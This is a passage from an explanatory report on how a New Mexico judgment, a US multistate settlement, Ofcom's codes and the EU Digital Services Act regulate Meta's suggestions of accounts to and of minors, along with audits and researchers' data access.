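To measure ties across groups, an auditor also needs to know which groups people belong to, which may include their politics, religion or ethnicity. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release had a label for each post's political leaning, though the code does not use it in ranking. They argue that inferring the politics of identifiable users comes close to processing what European law treats as especially sensitive data. An auditor who assigned such labels to measure segregation would face the same objection.

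Some audit designs expose less personal data. An extension can count shared friends or ties across groups on the user's own computer and send researchers only the totals. Auditors can also run calculations on the company's servers and take away only the results, with a little random noise added so that nobody can deduce one person's data. An error of ten from this noise hardly matters in a count of 200,000 ties across groups, but it could change a count of 20 prohibited pairs to 10 or 30. To count those pairs accurately, and to check whether the recorded ages are right, an auditor needs to see the individual records under a duty of confidentiality. A court or regulator may have to order the company to provide them.

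## What courts and regulators have ordered

On August 6, 2026, a New Mexico judge banned Meta from suggesting children to adults they aren't connected to. Twenty days later, Meta settled a much larger case with most of the other US states. The United Kingdom and the European Union regulate the same platforms through general laws on online safety, which the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission enforce. These rules differ in what they require of suggestions, who checks compliance, and who can see the result.

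| Rules | Requirement for suggested accounts | Who checks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico judgment | No minors suggested to unconnected adults | The state's lawyers and the court | The public, through reports that Meta files in court |
| Settlement with US states | No general ban in the official summaries | An independent auditor | A committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public |
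| Ofcom's codes | No suggestions to children, or of children, on services with a significant risk of grooming | Ofcom | Mainly Ofcom |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms must assess and reduce risks, with no specific ban | Yearly auditors and the Commission | The public, through edited reports, and approved researchers |

### New Mexico's rule about pairs

The ban is one of several orders about children's connections, all of which apply only in New Mexico. Minors' Instagram accounts must be private by default, and Meta may not recommend a minor's private account to anyone. If Leo, the 15-year-old from Ana's running club, lived there, Meta would stop suggesting him to his classmates as well as to Ana. On Facebook, minors can by default be friends only with other minors. Adults can't message minors they aren't connected to. Changing the defaults requires a parent's or guardian's consent,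 or proof that the minor is legally independent.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court barred Meta from recommending minors to unconnected adults, but its order doesn't expressly bar Meta from recommending adults to minors, although the judge had found that the software did both. If Instagram suggested an adult to a minor and the minor followed him, the two might count as "connected", which the order doesn't define, and the ban on messages might no longer apply. The minor would still have some protection because Meta must keep its existing features for teenagers, but its filter for suspicious adults has let some through before.

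Judge Bryan Biedscheid could order this rule partly because of how he read two American laws. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The First Amendment to the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, including a platform's own choices about what to publish.

Meta argued that Section 230 blocked the whole nuisance claim. Biedscheid disagreed, ruling that the duty Meta had allegedly broken didn't come from its role as a publisher, because the state was suing over the effects of Meta's features, not over users' posts. He relied on similar rulings elsewhere, including one that let a lawsuit proceed over a Snapchat "speed filter" and a reward system that together encouraged dangerous behavior.

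That ruling allowed the claim, but each remedy still had to comply with Section 230 and the First Amendment. The state also wanted changes to Meta's algorithms, but Biedscheid refused to order any. He called these requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable." He also thought they would probably violate both laws because they would directly alter how Meta displays content.

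A rule that limits friend suggestions by age is easier to apply and enforce than an order to rank posts for teenagers' well-being. To decide whether the software may suggest Leo to Karl, an engineer needs to know only their ages and whether they are already connected, regardless of what either has posted. To follow the order about well-being, the engineer would have to define well-being and then change which posts teenagers see and in what order. A judge can tell whether Meta has broken the first rule, but would have to argue with experts about whether it has broken the second.

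Biedscheid also considered fairness to Meta, since its competitors use ranking algorithms, autoplay and endless scrolling too but weren't in court. He compared Meta to a polluting factory. A court can order the owner to stop the pollution, but in his view the state's plan for the algorithms was like taking control of the factory from its owner. He left decisions about features used across the industry to legislatures and government agencies.

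The distinction between pairing accounts and ranking content is less clear than this suggests, because choosing which accounts to show is also a choice about what to display, and a profile contains words and pictures that its owner supplied. *Anderson v. TikTok*, one of the rulings Biedscheid relied on, treated an algorithm's selections as the platform's own expression. That reasoning weakens a company's defense under Section 230, which covers only other people's content, but strengthens its defense under the First Amendment. Meta could use it against the ban on suggestions. The state could reply that the ban depends on people's ages and whether they are connected, regardless of what they say.

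Other courts have ruled differently. One refused to block a California law restricting personalized feeds for minors while Meta challenged it. The court concluded that Meta was unlikely to prove that its feeds are expressive, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026). If higher courts agree, American states may be able to regulate ranking. A federal appeals court blocked a California rule against showing minors the number of likes on a post, whereas Biedscheid ordered Meta to hide those numbers by default because they have little to do with content.

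### Who checks Meta in New Mexico

New Mexico had asked for a child safety monitor. Judge Biedscheid refused because the monitor would have chosen what to measure, decided what level was acceptable, and might have pushed Meta toward a different product. Instead, Meta must file public reports on its own compliance in the court case every June and December for five years. New Mexico can ask any agency or outside expert to review Meta's compliance and can ask the court for penalties. If one requirement causes repeated disputes, the judge may still appoint a monitor for it.

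This arrangement is open, but it relies on Meta's own account. The order doesn't require the reports to include the rate of prohibited suggestions, so Meta could report that its filter is running without saying how many minors it misses.

The judgment also requires Meta to keep its programs for outside researchers open, including the Meta Content Library. University oversight boards will decide who is qualified, which methods are ethical and which studies are worthwhile, so Meta can no longer turn down researchers who criticize it. But the library still won't show researchers which accounts Instagram suggested to which users.

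These orders may take years to have any effect. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, told Source NM that the appeal could take "months, if not years." If Meta posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, so a long appeal would delay the protections without shortening them.

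### The settlement with most US states

Meta settled its larger case early in a trial in Oakland, California. The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, which will receive up to 17.1 billion dollars, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta (2026) counts 52 attorneys general and about 18 billion dollars because it includes Texas, which announced its own settlement. About 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making their own payments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The federal court entered the judgment the same day the parties requested it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

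The terms limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block access between midnight and 6 a.m., apart from messages, unless a parent loosens the limits. The terms on social connections are weaker than New Mexico's. Meta says it will keep teenagers' accounts private by default and make it harder for "potentially suspicious adults" to find, follow or interact with them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) describes a broader restriction, under which adults can't message teenagers or see their accounts unless the teenager has chosen to connect with them.

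Neither summary mentions a ban on suggesting teenagers to all unconnected adults, and neither does the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta promises to make teenagers harder to find, which could include removing them from suggestions, but only for adults its software has already flagged as suspicious. A rule against seeing a teenager's account would make a suggestion less useful to a stranger, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the software from showing the teenager's name and a button to send a request.

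The agreement does give parents who supervise a teenager's account a way to notice a new tie. Under a clause quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2026) in its detailed review of the terms, Meta must tell these parents each day about any adult the teenager has communicated with directly for the first time, and provide a link to the adult's profile. The profile may show the adult's town and the contacts the adult and teenager have in common. But the notice comes after the conversation has begun, and the shared contacts could mislead a parent. Karl would look like a family friend if he had already befriended three of Leo's teammates.

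### A feed without personalization

Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow within four months of the settlement taking effect. Teenagers can make this feed their default, and parents who supervise an account can require it. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said that being able to turn off algorithmic feeds would help combat compulsive use (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

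Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, called this term of the Meta settlement a missed opportunity in an interview for *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026). She said that few people change their default settings and that the option covers only the home feed. She also argued that users dislike chronological feeds, and would have preferred a term that let them choose the people, themes and kinds of content they see.

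Teenagers who use the option will probably also find fewer new accounts to follow, because they will no longer see strangers' posts. But they will keep the ties they already have, and Instagram can still suggest people elsewhere in the app.

### An auditor with access but little power

The settlement gives an outsider far more access to Meta's systems than the New Mexico case did. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will agree on an independent auditor. A clause quoted by EFF entitles the auditor to access Meta's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data where these are reasonably relevant to the settlement's terms. The auditor will review compliance every year for five years, although most of the terms last for ten.

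Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but other recommendations aren't binding. The participating states can ask the courts to enforce the agreement, but it gives private citizens no new right to sue. JURIST reports that the public will get summaries of the findings. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed independent checks but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

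New Mexico gets public reports that Meta writes about itself, while the other states get an independent report of which the public may see only a summary. An auditor with raw data could calculate how often Instagram suggests teenagers to adults. But without a clear rule against such suggestions, it's unclear whether the audit would cover this.

The settlement, as quoted by EFF, also requires that within two years Meta's own methods mistake no more than 5 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, not counting people who deliberately evade the check. In a state with 100,000 teenagers in each age group, Meta could treat 15,000 of these teenagers as adults and still comply. New Mexico's judge ordered Meta to keep improving its methods but set no error rate. A state that wanted a dependable ban on suggesting minors to adults would need both New Mexico's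 rule about pairs and a limit on age errors, probably a stricter one than the settlement's.

Under both the judgment and the settlement, when Meta finds an account that belongs to a child under 13, it must check the child's friends for other underage accounts. This is a sensible use of homophily, since children mostly befriend children, but it also means that Meta may question a person's age because of who their friends are.

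### Arguments over the settlement

Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that the agreement includes many of the protections her organization had fought for and "at least some independent oversight of Meta." She still would have preferred that the trial continue so the public could hear more of the evidence. The privacy group EPIC sees value in an enforceable minimum but notes that many of the terms overlap with state laws and with features Meta already claimed to offer.

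Some critics think the agreement doesn't address the main problem. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) calls young people's attention "the inventory" that Meta sells. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and doesn't deal with the default algorithms. This criticism also applies to friend suggestions, because the published terms still let Meta rank the people it suggests by predicted engagement.

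Others think the settlement goes too far. EFF objects that Meta will have to assess the age of every user in the participating states, including adults, and collect more data about teenagers. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the agreement jawboning, meaning that the government pressures a company into restricting speech that the government couldn't restrict directly. He points out that Meta had warned that it could be liable for up to $1.4 trillion. Few companies would feel free to refuse under such a threat, though the parties declared that they had agreed freely.

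Kosseff's strongest examples are the content rules, such as the limits on posts about gambling and "risky stunts." A ban on suggesting minors to strangers would be easier to defend, because it removes no posts and still lets people search for someone they know. The published terms are firmer about likes than about these suggestions, which is odd if the states wanted protections that could survive a court challenge.

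### Ofcom's rule for children

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and activity, including grooming. Ofcom's first codes of practice under the Act took effect in March 2025. Under these codes, platforms should not suggest connections to children or suggest children as connections to other users. The codes call these suggestions "network expansion prompts."

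Unlike New Mexico's order, Ofcom's rule covers both directions: suggesting adults to children and suggesting children to adults. It also covers suggestions between children, which protects them from an adult who poses as a child. Under the codes, strangers also shouldn't be able to message children or see lists of their connections. Without the last measure, Karl could befriend one swimmer and copy her teammates' names from her friends list.

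The measures apply to services with a high risk of grooming, and to those with a medium risk and more than seven million monthly UK users. Children can switch off these default settings, but a platform should give them information about the risks when they try to. The measures also rely on the platform's existing means of identifying children. A company that follows the codes counts as having met the relevant duties under the Act. It can choose other measures, but must be able to show that they work. Ofcom can fine companies up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

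Ofcom's second set of codes, in force since July 2025, regulates ranking. Under these codes, platforms whose recommender systems pose a risk to children should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful content less prominent. Biedscheid thought an American court probably couldn't order changes to how Meta displays content. Ofcom isn't constrained by Section 230 or the First Amendment, and its rules cover the whole industry, so they put no single company at a disadvantage.

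The British rule also blocks suggestions that children would find useful. A girl who moves to a new town may want the software to suggest her new classmates, but it can't distinguish them from strangers who might harm her. She can still search for them by name or meet them at school. Children who don't fit in locally and hope to find others like themselves probably lose more from the rule.

### The European Union's approach

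The EU's Digital Services Act sets out a process for managing risks rather than a list of banned suggestions. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Each year, these platforms must assess whether their services create serious risks in areas such as fundamental rights, elections, public health and the protection of minors, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

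An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks compliance every year. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company must later publish the audit and its risk assessment, but can remove confidential information. The public therefore sees more than under the American settlement, though the published audits of Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical.

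The Act also requires these platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Its definition of recommender systems covers automated systems that suggest specific information to users, which seems broad enough to include friend recommenders. It's less clear what a friend suggestion without profiling would look like. European data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests or behavior. A model that predicts whether Ana will accept Eve as a friend fits that definition, while an alphabetical list of the people in Ana's address book probably doesn't. A count of mutual friends is harder to classify.

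In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court enforced users' right to a feed without profiling. It ruled for Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, and ordered Meta to let users in the Netherlands choose such a feed and keep that choice. Until then, Facebook and Instagram had returned users to the personalized feed when they reopened the app. A private organization brought this case, whereas the American settlement does not let private parties sue over breaches of its terms.

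The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, are closer to Ofcom's codes. They recommend private accounts by default and advise platforms to rely more on what children say they want than on records of their behavior. They also advise against letting anyone add a child to a group without the child's explicit consent. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms meet their duty to protect minors.

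The European Commission has focused its enforcement on transparency and feeds. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for using a misleading verification badge, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and failing to give researchers access to public data. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including its personalized recommendations, was addictive and broke the law. None of these actions concerned suggestions of people to befriend or follow.

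The most useful part of the European law for studying social ties is its rule on data access. Since October 2025, researchers who need a large platform's internal data to study serious risks can apply to a national regulator for access. The Commission's detailed rules give examples of what they can request, including users' networks of relationships, the data behind personalized recommendations and the results of tests on new features. New Mexico took the decision about access away from Meta, but the European rules cover much more of the data.

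### Ties that no rule covers

The specific rules on suggesting people protect only children. None of these instruments sets out how a company may suggest adults to one another, even where the suggestions affect their chances of finding a job or show a person someone they have been avoiding. The Digital Services Act could apply if such effects posed a serious risk to a protected area such as fundamental rights, but each company makes the first assessment of that risk itself.

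Courts and regulators have paid even less attention to groups. British and European rules give children some control over whether others can add them to a group, but don't specifically ban suggesting a lawful conspiracy group to an adult, as Facebook did to the fictional Carol Smith. Facebook stopped suggesting political groups voluntarily, and it could start again if it judged the risks acceptable.

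No rule sets a standard for the network as a whole. If a platform drew nine in ten of its suggestions from people's existing circles, each suggested connection could be lawful, yet after some years the circles might have far fewer ties between them than they otherwise would. A court that applied New Mexico's test would ask for an objective limit, and nobody has agreed on how many ties between groups a healthy network should have. Regulators could start by requiring measurement. With a platform's suggestion logs and the results of its experiments, European researchers could estimate how its recommender changes ties between groups before anyone wrote a rule.
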